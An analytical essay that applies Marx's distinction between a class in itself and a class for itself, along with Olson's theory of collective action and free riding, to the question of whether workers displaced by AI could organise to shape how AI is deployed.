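# Class in itself and class for itself: could workers displaced by AI organise to shape its deployment?

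## Marx's distinction and the question about AI

In Marxist theory, a *class in itself* is a set of people who share an economic position and the interests that go with it, whether or not they know it. They become a *class for itself* once they recognise those interests as common and act on them together, in politics as well as at work. Class formation is the process by which people in similar positions become, or fail to become, an organised group.

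AI systems now do a growing amount of work that people used to do for a wage or a fee. Could the people who lose out organise, and if they did, could they influence what happens with AI? A handful of companies decide how to build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI), employers decide how to use them, and governments decide how to regulate both. People already use the language of class to discuss tech workers. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, interviews two organisers from the American tech workers' movement, and Ma (2026), in *The rise of white-collar socialists*, reports the view that many tech workers are working class. But Smith's organisers have built their movement among companies' current employees, and what holds for them may not hold for people who have lost their jobs.

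### The passage of 1847

For the distinction, Marxists usually cite a passage in the last few pages of Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847). The book is a polemic against Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a French anarchist who had argued the year before that strikes are futile because, if workers win higher wages, prices rise to match and everyone ends up with a dearth. Proudhon added that the economic system itself, as well as the French penal code, made strikes illegal.

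Marx denied all of it, "except that two and two make four". He argued that if wages and prices doubled together, nobody would be richer or poorer, and that a general rise in wages would come out of profits. It would hurt least in industries with many machines and few workers, whose profits would stay above the average for a while, until competition forced their prices down. A successful wave of strikes might therefore make machine-made goods cheaper. Whatever one thinks of the price theory, the conclusion Marx needed was that employers and workers have a real conflict over how to divide the day's product. France had banned unions since 1791, but Parliament in England had lifted its ban by 1825. Marx took this as evidence that legal bans are lifted once workers' organisations become an economic fact.

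Like Proudhon, the economists and socialists of the day told workers not to form "combinations", as unions were then called. The economists warned that unions would bring in machines sooner, and the socialists thought unions a distraction from building a new society. Marx partly agreed with the economists. He wrote that strikes in England had regularly led to the invention of new machines, and that the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, had put the rebellious spinners out of action. This is probably the most uncomfortable remark in the chapter for anyone thinking about AI, because it presents automation as one way employers respond to workers organising.

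Marx then describes how a class forms. Big factories bring together large numbers of strangers. They compete for work, which divides them, but they all want to keep their wages up, which gives them a common interest against their boss. So they form unions, which are local and temporary at first, then become permanent and federated as the employers also join forces. Eventually members will give up a good part of their wages to keep the union alive, which amazed English economists, who thought unions existed only for the sake of wages. At that point the union takes on a political character. Marx's evidence was the National Association of United Trades, with 80,000 members, and the Chartists, the mass movement for the vote.

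The famous sentences sum this up, and each phrase in them matters:

- Economic conditions first turned the mass of the people into workers. Nobody chose the position.
- Capital then created for this mass "a common situation, common interests". (Some English versions have the "combination" of capital doing this and others its "domination". The second suggests that working for capitalists is enough, and the first that capitalists have to act together.)
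- The mass is therefore "already a class as against capital, but not yet for itself". The word "already" puts something before unity, and the phrase "as against capital" defines that something by its opponent.
- In the struggle the mass unites and "constitutes itself as a class for itself". The workers do this themselves, by fighting. No party or teacher does it for them.
- The interests they defend become class interests, where before they were the interests of one trade or one mill.
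- "But the struggle of class against class is a political struggle." It ends up at the state, whatever it began with.

In Marx's account, nearly everything that turns a class in itself into a class for itself happens at a workplace, where workers are gathered together, share an employer and have a wage to defend. Someone who loses a job to AI loses all three at once, and Marx does not explain in the 1847 chapter how such a person would come to join any organisation. This gap does not refute Marx, who was writing about factory workers, but applying the passage to displaced workers requires further argument.

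### Andrew's correction

The phrase "class in itself" does not occur in the passage. Edward Andrew (1983), in *Class in Itself and Class Against Capital*, argued that Marx never distinguished a class in itself from a class for itself, although he is widely believed to have done so. Marx contrasted the class for itself with the class against capital. The French original has *vis-à-vis du capital*, and the German translation by Bernstein and Kautsky has *gegenüber dem Kapital*. Neither contains *an sich*, the Hegelian "in itself".

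The two terms were in print as a pair by 1921, when Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, defined a class *an sich* in his textbook *Historical Materialism* as one "not yet conscious of itself as such" and a class *für sich* as one already conscious of its social role. He credited both expressions to Marx and quoted the 1847 passage in support, but that passage contains only one of them. By the time Andrew wrote, both admirers of the distinction, such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen, and critics of it, such as the political scientist Adam Przeworski, attributed it to Marx.

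The wording matters because, as Andrew explains, Cohen thinks a person's class depends only on their place in the network of property relations, not on consciousness, culture, politics or behaviour. A class in itself could therefore exist without any conflict, whereas a class against capital requires an opponent and some kind of fight. Andrew supports this with a line from *The German Ideology*, where Marx and Engels hold that separate individuals form a class only in so far as they have to wage a common battle against another class, and are otherwise hostile competitors. Cohen's best counterexample was Marx's description of the French peasants, who seem to be a class in one respect and not in another. Andrew answers that even there Marx counted a distinct culture and hostile opposition to other classes among the things that made the peasants a class, and Cohen's definition leaves both out.

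If Andrew is right that the first term is already political, a shared loss is not enough to make people a class of any kind. An illustrator and a call-centre worker who have both lost income to the same AI model share a grievance, but until they oppose somebody together they are closer to two competitors with similar bad luck. Andrew's reading also implies that political institutions help to make a class, whereas on the older reading they only express a class that already exists. If so, labour law, unemployment insurance and even official statistics may affect who comes to see themselves as sharing a situation.

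Andrew's main concern was that if a class exists in itself, with objective interests its members have not noticed, then someone with the right theory can work out what those members ought to want. Andrew connects this to Lenin and to the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who held that class consciousness need not be anything an actual worker has ever thought or felt. Intellectuals then decide when a class is "for itself". If a class instead begins in conflict, its members find out what they want during it. The warning applies to anyone, Marxist or not, who is tempted to announce what workers displaced by AI "really" want from AI policy.

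The historian Bruce Levine reads Marx differently. In *A Flawed Conception of Class* (2013), he cites the same sentences to argue that for Marx and Engels economic forces create classes, whose members may only later understand their situation. The word "already" supports Levine's reading, as does the sentence before it, which explains the class by what capital did and mentions no fight. Elsewhere in his own book, Marx describes a struggle between the classes that begins before either side has felt or understood it, and that shows itself at first only in "partial and momentary conflicts". This seems to fall between Levine's position and Andrew's, with conflict coming early and understanding late. Andrew is plainly right about Marx's wording, but the text is less decisive about the theory. "Class in itself" is still a usable label for a shared position, as long as readers remember that the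 label came later and that Marx's own phrase describes a class opposed to capital.

In the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the English historian E. P. Thompson rejected the idea that a class can exist before it is conscious of itself, so the usual pairing of Marx and Thompson combines two different theories.

### Who counts as displaced

People tend to picture a worker displaced by AI as someone who has been made redundant, which is roughly how official American statistics define displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers wage and salary workers aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. It excludes the self-employed, graduates who never got a first job, and people who kept a job at lower pay. The questionnaire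 does not list AI as a reason, so someone whose post was abolished because a model now does the work is counted with people whose posts disappeared in an ordinary reorganisation.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in November 2025, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due" to AI. They would also have to report the posts they had decided not to refill for the same reason, along with AI-related hiring and retraining. Counting unfilled posts goes some way towards counting people who never get hired. But the bill covers only posts that somebody occupied in the previous quarter, so it misses jobs that a company would have created and didn't. The count of unfilled posts would not name anyone, and employers would not have to report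 pay cuts.

Freelancers fit neither definition, although they were among the first to lose income to AI. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, a Marxist and Ricardian analysis, cites Hui and colleagues (2023), who found that generative AI had displaced online freelancers and lowered their incomes.

For the question of organising, it makes sense to define a displaced worker more widely than either of these definitions does, as someone who has lost a job, hours or pay, or missed out on a first job, because AI does the work. This covers three groups in quite different situations. People who lose a job know which employer cut it and when, and they may still be in touch with colleagues who lost theirs at the same time. People who were never hired usually can't tell whether AI was the reason, because employers don't tell them about vacancies that were never created. People on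 lower pay or shorter hours still have an employer or clients, so they have some work they could refuse to do. A coalition of "the displaced" would have to keep all three groups together. Estimating the size of each group requires labour-market data, and attribution is hard in every case, because an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason.

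### Three tests

The question about AI can then be divided into three. Do displaced workers share a position, meaning similar losses, compatible interests and a common opponent? Do they come to see this and organise? Once organised, do they have the power to change a decision that a developer, an employer or a government would otherwise have made?

People who share a class position do not reliably recognise it. Bukharin thought a class was rarely conscious of its general interests from the start, for four reasons: the conflicts in an economy show up late in its development, a new class is a mixture of people from older groups, learning one's interests takes time and experience of battle, and the ruling class works to prevent that learning. All four could apply to displaced workers, especially the second, since AI takes work from people with very different incomes and training. Benkler and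 Syed go further in *Reconstructing Class Analysis*, arguing that living under a class relation does not guarantee even an oppositional consciousness, and that building resistance takes coalition politics. If they are right, we should not expect displaced workers to find one another spontaneously, however much they have in common.

The existence of an organisation does not settle the second test either, because other people can set one up on behalf of the displaced. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports on a new bipartisan nonprofit that aims to help Americans who are out of work because of AI. Such a group may do a lot of good, but it would be evidence of a class for itself only if displaced workers joined it, ran it and used it to press their own demands.

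Organisation doesn't guarantee power, either. Marx's spinners were organised enough to revolt, but the self-acting mule defeated them. A group's power also depends on which decision it wants to influence. A photograph with Smith's article shows members of the New York Times Guild rallying outside their employer's building in May 2026 for stronger AI protections. They could put pressure on the paper because they worked there, but they had no obvious leverage over the companies that build frontier models. Someone who had already lost a job at the paper would have had less leverage over it. A union contract may determine how one firm uses AI without affecting the training of the next model, and a law on reporting layoffs may pass without changing how anyone deploys AI.

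The tests do not have to be met in order, and a group can get its way before it fully understands itself as a class. Andrew points out that the French bourgeoisie took power while it still depended on aristocratic political and cultural forms, and became a class for itself only many years after the revolution. Influence can also come from people outside the group. Senators may write a bill about AI and jobs because they are worried about voters, many of whom have not yet lost work, so Hawley and Warner's bill is not in itself evidence that displaced workers organised to get it.

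## What Marx said about how a class forms and about people put out of work

The 1847 passage describes workers in the factory but leaves out those who are dismissed. Marx wrote about both groups over the next twenty years, though mostly in different texts. In 1848 he and Friedrich Engels set out the steps by which workers become a class. In 1852 he described people who share a position but fail to become a class, and in 1867 he explained unemployment. Together, these texts describe a way for people without jobs to organise, but it depends on people who still have jobs.

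### From one factory to a party

Marx and Engels, in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), begin with workers who have no organisation of their own. Individual workers, then the workers of one factory, then those of one trade in one district fight the employer who directly exploits them. They smash machines, burn factories and destroy competing imports, hoping to regain the status workmen had in the Middle Ages. They are still "an incoherent mass scattered over the whole country", and competition for work divides them. When they do act together, it is because the bourgeoisie, the class that owns capital, has mobilised them against its own enemies, such as kings and landowners.

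Marx and Engels thought the growth of industry would change this in six steps:

1. Employers gather workers in larger masses, and the workers begin to feel their strength. This step needs people to be at work together, because the factory does the gathering.
2. Machinery wipes out the differences between kinds of labour and pushes wages down to much the same low level. People needn't share a building for this to happen. Freelancers in different cities whose rates all fall towards the price of the same AI tool are going through something similar, although they may not know it.
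3. Commercial crises make wages fluctuate and better machines make jobs insecure, so a quarrel between one worker and one employer starts to look like a quarrel between two classes. Someone who has just lost a job can see this as well as anyone.
4. Workers form unions to keep wages up, and permanent associations to pay for future revolts. This takes a wage to defend and an employer to bargain with.
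5. Railways and other modern communications put workers in different places in touch, and their local struggles merge into a national one. Contact is enough here, and it can happen outside work.
6. The organised class becomes a political party and wins laws, such as the ten-hours bill in England, by exploiting splits among the bourgeoisie. A party can take in members who have no job.

Only gathering in factories and forming unions strictly require a workplace, but the other steps built on these. The railways connected local struggles that were already under way, and the party grew out of the unions. Displaced workers have better communications than the Victorians did, but these cannot connect local struggles that nobody has started.

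Marx and Engels add that workers' victories are usually temporary, and that the lasting gain from a fight is the wider union it leaves behind. They say competition among workers keeps breaking up this union, but that it re-forms stronger each time. They mostly assert that it returns stronger rather than argue for it, and history has not supported their conclusion that the workers' victory was inevitable. The sequence they describe may still be right about what helps people organise.

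### The peasants who could not represent themselves

Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, won the French presidency in December 1848 and overthrew the parliamentary republic three years later. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx argued that the new ruler represented the most numerous class in France, the peasants who farmed their own small plots.

Millions of these families lived in similar conditions but had almost nothing to do with one another. Each grew most of what it consumed, so it lived more by working the land than by dealing with other people. A smallholding left no room for a division of labour, and poverty and bad roads isolated the families further. Marx compared the result to potatoes in a sack. He argued that the peasants formed a class in so far as their way of life, interests and culture set them against other classes, but not in so far as their identical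 interests produced "no community, no national bond, and no political organization". They therefore could not assert their interests in their own name and had to be represented. Their representative would also be their master, an unlimited government that protected them from the other classes and sent them "rain and sunshine from above".

Dismissed office workers share the isolation that mattered most to Marx in the case of the peasants. Each looks for work alone, and the hundreds who apply for the same vacancy are rivals who never meet. But unlike the peasants, they have excellent communications and years of experience depending on colleagues, running meetings and writing documents together, which should help them. If a company dismisses several thousand of them on one day, they may be closer to the factory workers, for a few months at least. Freelancers whose commissions stop one at a time,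 and graduates who never get a first job, are much closer to the peasants.

Displaced workers also have a disadvantage in organising that peasants did not. A peasant expected to remain a peasant, whereas most people who lose an office job hope to find work again as soon as possible. Someone who expects to leave the group within months has little reason to build an organisation for it.

The peasants had some power, since Marx thought Bonaparte's rule rested on them, but they could not control the man they had put in office. A charity for people displaced by AI, or a senator's bill about them, fits this pattern better than the one in the Manifesto, though a senator who has to win elections is very different from Bonaparte.

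Marx also reported that some peasants rebelled, which the potato comparison tends to hide. Under the republic of 1848–51, village mayors clashed with the government's prefects, and schoolmasters competed with priests for the peasants' loyalty. The bourgeoisie removed the schoolmasters, deposed the mayors and sent in troops. After the coup, part of the peasantry took up arms against the ruler they had voted for. Three years of open politics had been enough to begin organising very scattered people. So on Marx's evidence, isolation explains only part of the peasants' passivity, and repression explains some of the rest.

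The French peasants had trouble identifying their opponent. Marx thought that mortgage lenders had replaced feudal lords in living off them. He claimed that the peasants paid as much mortgage interest each year as Britain paid on its entire national debt, and he saw urban workers as their natural allies. Many peasants looked to Louis-Napoleon instead, because his uncle Napoleon had secured them their land. Workers who can't tell whether they lost their job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager have a similar problem.

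### The surplus population

In chapter 25 of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx argued that capitalism regularly produces more workers than it needs. He divided capital into constant capital, which buys machinery and materials, and variable capital, which pays wages. As industry mechanises, constant capital grows faster than variable capital. In his illustration the ratio between them rises from 1:1 to 2:1 and eventually to 7:1, so the share spent on wages falls from a half to a third and finally to an eighth.

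If the ratio is *r* to 1, wages make up 1/(1 + *r*) of total capital. An industry with a capital of 100 spends 50 on wages when the ratio is 1:1, but at 7:1 it needs a capital of 400 to spend the same amount. The wage bill can still grow, but only if capital grows faster than 1 + *r*. Marx expected this to happen often, with the number of workers growing more slowly than capital. The arithmetic doesn't show that the ratio must rise, and he conceded that many circumstances modify the law. Still, an employer who cuts the payroll and pays for an AI model instead is making the shift he had in mind.

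The people left over are a *surplus population*, meaning surplus to what capital needs at the time, even if another economy could feed or employ them. Marx also called them the industrial reserve army. Industry went through boom and slump about every ten years, and it needed workers who were already available when trade improved because it could not wait for a new generation to grow up. In slumps their competition weighed on wages, and in booms it kept the demands of employed workers in check. Marx's example was English farming between 1849 and 1859, when so many labourers left for the army, the railways, the factories and the mines that wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings a week. The farmers brought in more machinery rather than wait for higher wages to produce more labourers, and soon there were too many labourers again.

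Marx distinguished three forms of surplus population:

- The *floating* form consists of workers whom modern industry dismisses and takes back as trade changes. It includes the boys whom factories employed in large numbers and mostly discharged when they grew up. Marx noted that employers complained of a shortage of hands while thousands were out of work, because the division of labour had tied those thousands to one branch of industry.
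- The *latent* form consists of country people who are about to be forced off the land. They become visible only when the towns offer them plenty of work.
- The *stagnant* form consists of people who do have work, but very irregularly, with the longest hours and the lowest pay. Many of them come from trades that machinery is destroying.

A programmer who is laid off and finds another job a year later belongs to the floating form. An illustrator who takes whatever small commissions are left, at any price, is close to the stagnant form. The latent form is tied to farming and is hard to apply here, though people who keep their jobs only because their employer has not yet automated them are in a comparable position.

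Marx also included people who never got a job. He wrote that machines "set free" the workers they replace and also "their future substitutes in the rising generation", and he described the difficulty of absorbing new workers as less evident than dismissal but no less real. His theory therefore covers all three groups of displaced workers. They share a position because capital does not currently need all of their labour, even if their daily lives have little in common.

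Marx expected workers to respond once they discovered that the more they produced, the less secure their jobs became, and that competition among them depended on how many people were out of work. They would then try, through trade unions and other means, to organise "a regular co-operation between employed and unemployed". Employers and their economists would complain that this broke the sacred law of supply and demand. Marx agreed that it would interfere with the law, and thought that was its purpose.

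This is as close as Marx came to telling displaced workers how to organise. Employed workers have a selfish reason to take part, because anyone desperate enough to accept less pay is a threat to them. Their unions already have the offices, funds and meetings that the unemployed lack. The chapter also suggests that the two groups could both demand shorter hours, which would help them both. Marx held that the overwork of some keeps others idle, and that if England reduced labour to "a rational amount" it would not have enough workers for its existing production. He left out nearly everything practical, such as whether the unemployed would pay dues or vote, and what would stop employed members from accepting a rise in exchange for other people's jobs.

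AI might also weaken this argument. A reserve army matters to employers because they expect to hire from it, or at least to threaten their staff with it. If a model does a copywriter's work for less than any person could live on, the threat to the remaining copywriters is the model's price. Unemployed copywriters no longer drive down wages, so those still employed have less to gain by co-operating with them. Marx's proposal works best in occupations where AI has displaced only some workers, and those who remain still compete with them and expect to be next. Where nobody is left in the job, the displaced would need allies from other trades.

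### The people Marx distrusted

Marx did not extend these hopes to everyone without regular work. In the Manifesto he and Engels dismissed the lumpenproletariat, the "dangerous class" at the bottom of the old society, as a "passively rotting mass". They thought a revolution might sweep some of it along, but that its conditions of life made it more likely to sell itself to reactionaries. In the *Eighteenth Brumaire* Marx counted the lumpenproletariat among Bonaparte's supporters, alongside soldiers whom Bonaparte bought with whisky and sausages. In *Capital* he left vagabonds, criminals and prostitutes out of his three categories of paupers.

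An unemployed spinner was therefore not part of the lumpenproletariat. The difference seems to be the tie to wage labour, since the spinner had worked for a wage, expected to do so again and might have a union to return to. But the distinction is not sharp, because someone whose whole occupation disappears could end up among Marx's paupers. These include people who could not adapt because the division of labour had fitted them for one task, and people he called demoralised.

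These passages contain more contempt than analysis. Marx himself wrote that the class behind Bonaparte was the peasants, who worked hard, so being out of work can't be what makes people follow a strongman. But he did identify a real risk, which is that people find it hard to oppose someone they depend on for their living.

The same worry came up in early American debates about computers and jobs. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* describes a 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, *The Triple Revolution*, which proposed a universal basic income because automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. The Marxists Leo Huberman and Paul Sweezy opposed it. They feared it would create a dependent and demoralised population living on an underfunded welfare system, and wanted public ownership and planning by workers. Their fear is reasonable if the government can cut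 the payment at will. But an income that people receive by right might even help them organise, because it would give them time and make it safer to antagonise a future employer.

### Who decides what a class wants

Marx usually wrote as if workers' interests were plain once one understood their position. In *Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1920) turned this into a method. The theorist asks what people would think and feel if they could grasp their situation, and the interests that arise from it, in relation to the whole of society. For Lukács, class consciousness consists of the rational reactions that the theorist "imputes" to a typical position in production. It is "neither the sum nor the average" of what the members of the class actually think. He thought these actual opinions mattered, but treated them as raw material for the historian.

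The idea has some appeal, because a man who blames immigrants for losing a job that his employer gave to an AI model has made a mistake, and his real interests don't seem to depend on it. But suppose a translator who has lost her clients understands everything about AI and the economy. She might want slower deployment, a share of the profits, public ownership of the models, or a few years' pay while she retrains. Which is rational depends on her age, her savings and how much she liked translating. Full information doesn't settle the question, so the theorist has to choose an answer, and Andrew's warning about intellectuals applies to that choice. Lukács's method is also hard to apply to people without work, because he derived his typical positions from production, which they have left, at least for now.

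Lukács also thought a class that can't see society as a whole may win a few battles but will lose in the end. A Hungarian Marxist had blamed force for the defeat of the German peasants in 1525, but Lukács insisted that the deepest reason was the peasants' class consciousness. His claim is hard to test, since one can say the same about any defeat afterwards. It does bring out a difference that matters for AI, because a group could win compensation for people who lose their jobs without having any say in what companies build next.

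In *Proletariat into a Class*, a chapter of his *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), Adam Przeworski rejected the idea that an economic class exists first and later becomes conscious. He argued that economic, political and ideological conditions together shape struggles, and that these struggles, whose outcome is partly open, organise, disorganise or reorganise classes. He also argued that class analysis has to cover people outside production, because capitalism necessarily leaves some labour power without productive employment. Raphael de Kadt, reviewing the book in 1989, quotes Przeworski's description of class formation as "perpetual and discontinuous", and stresses that class formation starts from individuals with different options. Divided labour markets create disunity by giving people different options.

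Notes from a 2011 seminar on the book, annotated by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, summarise the idea that people struggle over who belongs to a class before classes struggle with each other. These disputes could be about whether a union lets members keep their vote after a layoff, whether it admits freelancers, or whether programmers count as workers or as the people who automate workers. On Przeworski's view, the answers help to determine whether a class of displaced workers ever exists, whereas for Lukács they could only bring people closer to interests they already had, or take them further away.

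Przeworski didn't apply this consistently. Zayim (2011), in *Interrogations #5*, pointed out at that seminar that Przeworski's study of voting counted only manual workers in fields such as mining, manufacturing and transport, along with retired workers and inactive adults in their households. It excluded salaried employees, the people AI affects most directly. Wright answered that manual workers are the easiest to unite, because the various dimensions of their position align, and that including other groups involves increasing trade-offs. According to Przeworski, parties lose votes by including them, because when a socialist party appeals to everyone as citizens, workers stop thinking of themselves as workers and start to vote like anybody else.

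Wright also knew of evidence against this. In a study of the Milwaukee socialists, Ruy Teixeira found that workers voted for the party at much higher rates once it began appealing to the middle class, even though their share of its vote fell from about 95% to 75%. This is only one American city, but it suggests that a campaign joining displaced professionals with warehouse workers would not automatically lose the warehouse workers.

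Recognising itself as a class is not enough under any of these positions. In *Why some classes are more successful than others*, Therborn objects to histories that treat the making of a class as only a matter of conscious identity, because what a class can do also depends on its place in the economy, its organisations and its resources. This applies especially to displaced workers, who lose their place in the economy when they lose their work.

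### When the professionals go first

An obvious objection to using Marx here is that AI is affecting workers in the reverse order. In the Manifesto, machines strip manual workers of their skills, and small shopkeepers and artisans sink into the working class because they have too little capital or their skills lose their value. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code) has reached designers, copywriters and programmers before plumbers. These professionals start with higher pay, more varied work and more status to lose. Marx and Engels expected the lower middle class to fight for its old position, and to become revolutionary only "in view of their impending transfer into the proletariat". If so, displaced professionals might campaign to protect their own credentials and ignore everyone else.

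It is less strange than it looks, though, that AI is affecting office workers before manual workers. Marx and Engels wrote in 1848 that the bourgeoisie had already turned the physician, the lawyer and the scientist into wage labourers. They even thought that ruined members of the upper classes would help the workers' movement by bringing education into it. And machines have been replacing manual labour for two centuries, so office workers come first only if one starts counting with AI. The Communist's *AI automation and the future of work*, from a British Marxist party, describes earlier automation as mainly affecting manufacturing and the present wave as affecting offices.

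Harry Braverman, an American metalworker and socialist, gave a stronger reply in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). According to Monthly Review, he built on a principle of the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage: an employer who divides a job into small tasks can pay for only the skill each task requires. Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" went further by having managers collect the knowledge workers had kept in their heads and take over the planning, leaving workers to follow instructions. Once a job is reduced to simple, specified steps, it is cheaper to staff and easier to automate.

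Braverman's argument covered more than factories. *The raw material of exploitation* (Greene, 2015) describes office staff and checkout workers as subject to the same loss of control, with management specifying their tasks down to the smallest detail. If so, management had often made office work easier to automate before AI arrived. A call-centre agent's job, for example, was easy to automate because the agent read from a script. The Communist cites a British survey in which 34% of workers now feel they have significant influence over their daily tasks, down from 62% in 1992. On Braverman's account, workers would have been losing control before generative AI, and most of those thirty years preceded it, but a survey of how people feel cannot show what caused the decline.

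The reply fits some professionals better than others. Many programmers and illustrators still planned their own work when AI models learned to do a good part of it, so they had not first gone through the long deskilling that Braverman described. Deskilling also does little to unite people after they are dismissed, because it makes workers more alike while they are still employed and can compare their experiences.

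Recent Marxist writers mostly treat generative AI as a continuation of earlier capitalist development. Jacobin's *The Rise and Fall of the Knowledge Worker* (2025), in a passage that Bunk reprints, suggests that something like industrial proletarianisation may gradually reach informational work. Jacobin's *The Class War on White-Collar Workers Is Just More Capitalism* (2026) rejects the popular theory that billionaires are waging a campaign against professionals in particular. It reports that American private employers added 22,000 jobs overall in January 2026 while professional services lost 57,000, and it sees this as capitalism working as intended. One month's figures cannot show that AI was responsible. But the explanation matters for organising, because professionals who think billionaires are targeting them have no obvious reason to join forces with anyone else, whereas they have many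 potential allies if they blame ordinary cost-cutting.

The International Communist League, a Trotskyist organisation, goes further and claims that workers' leverage becomes more concentrated as production becomes more integrated, and that they lack only organisation and consciousness. It also expects educated young people to fall into the working class and find their fate tied to it. The claim about leverage may hold for people who run data centres or ports, but it doesn't hold for graduates who were never hired, because they have no work to withhold.

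Monthly Review draws a more interesting idea from Marx's notion of the "collective worker", meaning all the people whose combined labour and knowledge go into production, including the knowledge built into machines. Marx contrasted two descriptions of an automatic factory. In the first, the collective worker is in charge and the machinery is its instrument, while in the second, the machinery is in charge and the workers are its organs. He thought the second described how capital uses machines, and the first could apply to any large-scale use of them. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture given on receiving a Marxist book prize, also opens with a passage from Marx on the collective worker.

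This suggests that people displaced by AI have a claim that the idea of the reserve army doesn't give them. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, images and code, much of which people wrote or drew for a living. An illustrator who has lost her commissions may have helped, without being asked, to make the model that replaced her, and so may a programmer or a translator. That would give them a reason to demand a say in how companies build and use the models, on top of any compensation for lost work, but it wouldn't give them a way to enforce that demand.

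## Theories of collective action: who organises and who has leverage

Marx expected workers to organise once they understood their position. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument that understanding isn't enough. People who know they all want the same thing may still do nothing, because each can leave the work to the others. Workers who do organise still need a way to make a company or a government give in, which is a separate problem with its own theory.

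### A million people and one bill

*Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary article that restates the argument of Olson's 1965 book, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farmer who pays no dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff still gets the higher price if it passes, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A rational, self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money. Olson applied the same reasoning to classes. If a government governs in the interests of the working class, every worker gains, including those who took no part in organising, so the shared interest gives no individual worker a reason to act on it.

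The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the conditions that tend to produce free riding: what each member gets depends mainly on what others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what others choose.

Displaced workers fit these conditions closely. Suppose AI has displaced a million people in one country, and a bill would pay each of them $10,000. Joining the campaign for the bill costs $100 in dues and lost evenings. Suppose also that the bill has no chance if nobody joins and a 50% chance if all million do, and that each new member adds equally to the odds. One person then raises the chance of success by 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in two million. The results are as follows:

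- The person who joins pays $100.
- That person's own expected gain is $10,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or half a cent.
- The expected gain to all million people together is $5,000.

The campaign would cost $100 million for an even chance of winning $10 billion, which is well worth it for the group. But each person who considers only their own gain would be spending $100 for an expected return of half a cent. If everyone reasons this way, nobody joins and the bill has no chance. Better information would not help, because nobody in the example is confused about AI or about who their opponent is.

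The result depends heavily on group size. If only 50 people stand to gain and the other assumptions stay the same, each of them adds one percentage point to the chance of success, which is worth exactly the $100 it costs. So 40 people dismissed by one office on the same day, who might each win another $10,000 in severance pay, could organise from self-interest alone.

On the same figures, joining takes little unselfishness. It produces $5,000 for displaced people as a whole, so anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than two cents of their own should join. In her lecture notes, *Collective action theory*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (2004) stresses that Olson's argument implies that people do not join social movements out of self-interest. She complains that even published sociologists often think he claimed the opposite.

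Unselfishness may not be enough to sustain a movement of a million strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments in which people became less willing to co-operate as the group grew. It also describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute, even when contributing would benefit them, because they hate others living off their effort. And $100 is a lot to ask of someone who has just lost their income.

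### Ways round the problem

Olson thought that large groups last only if they find something that works like a tax, which he called a selective incentive. This is a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed. Unions had the picket line and the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations deducted dues from the rebates that farm co-operatives paid their customers. Professional associations offered journals, certification, referrals and insurance.

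He used the unemployed as an example of people who have nothing of the kind. They share an interest, he wrote, "but they are nowhere organized for collective action", because they can't make membership a condition of employment and don't gather at workplaces where they could picket. He was right that they can't make membership compulsory in this way, but "nowhere" is too strong, since people out of work organised on a large scale between the wars.

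An organisation can attract members by offering insurance, which doesn't require an employer. AARP, the American association for people over 50, grew out of a scheme to get health insurance for retired teachers, and it now has tens of millions of members. In Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Belgium, unions have long helped to run unemployment insurance, so workers have a reason to contact a union when they lose a job. An organisation of displaced workers could offer health cover, legal help with severance, or access to paid work. People who join for the insurance may not care much about AI policy, although their dues would still pay for lobbying.

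Oliver, following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, adds two non-material rewards: the company and respect of other members, and the feeling of doing the right thing. Dismissed workers may value company more than most people do because they have just lost their colleagues. Online groups for people laid off by the same firm already provide that company.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that the workers AI affects are often highly skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the workers harmed by earlier machines. Olson's history partly supports this, because doctors and lawyers usually organised before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. But a large part of the lawyers' advantage was that their association could control who practised. Programmers, copywriters and illustrators never had that control. Their savings,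 contacts and experience of running things help them organise, but only professions in which the law still requires a licensed human have the kind of advantage Olson meant.

Federations of small groups are another way round the problem. Olson noted that they can use social pressure within each group, which a mass organisation can't. A million displaced people could in principle form 25,000 groups of 40. Former colleagues could do this most easily, but their shared fight over severance ends within months, and in a campaign for a national bill each group faces the same half-cent problem as before. Freelancers and people who were looking for a first job have no former colleagues to organise with.

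Oliver and her co-author Gerald Marwell shifted attention from the average member to people with unusually strong interests or unusually large resources. On their theory of critical mass, a movement needs enough of these people to get it going, but not everyone who would benefit. What they have to do depends on how much each new contribution adds. Sometimes each adds more than the last, so others want to join once a few people have made the early contributions. When each adds less than the last, a few people can supply nearly everything, and the rest have no reason to help. Often the first pattern gives way to the second.

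Suppose instead that politicians ignore the campaign until it has 100,000 members, and the whole 50% chance is gained between 100,000 and 200,000. Each member in that range adds one in 200,000 to the chance, which is worth five cents to the member and $50,000 to displaced people as a whole. Five cents still doesn't justify $100, so a bandwagon would not persuade purely selfish people. But once somebody else has recruited the first 100,000, an unselfish person has ten times as much reason to join as before.

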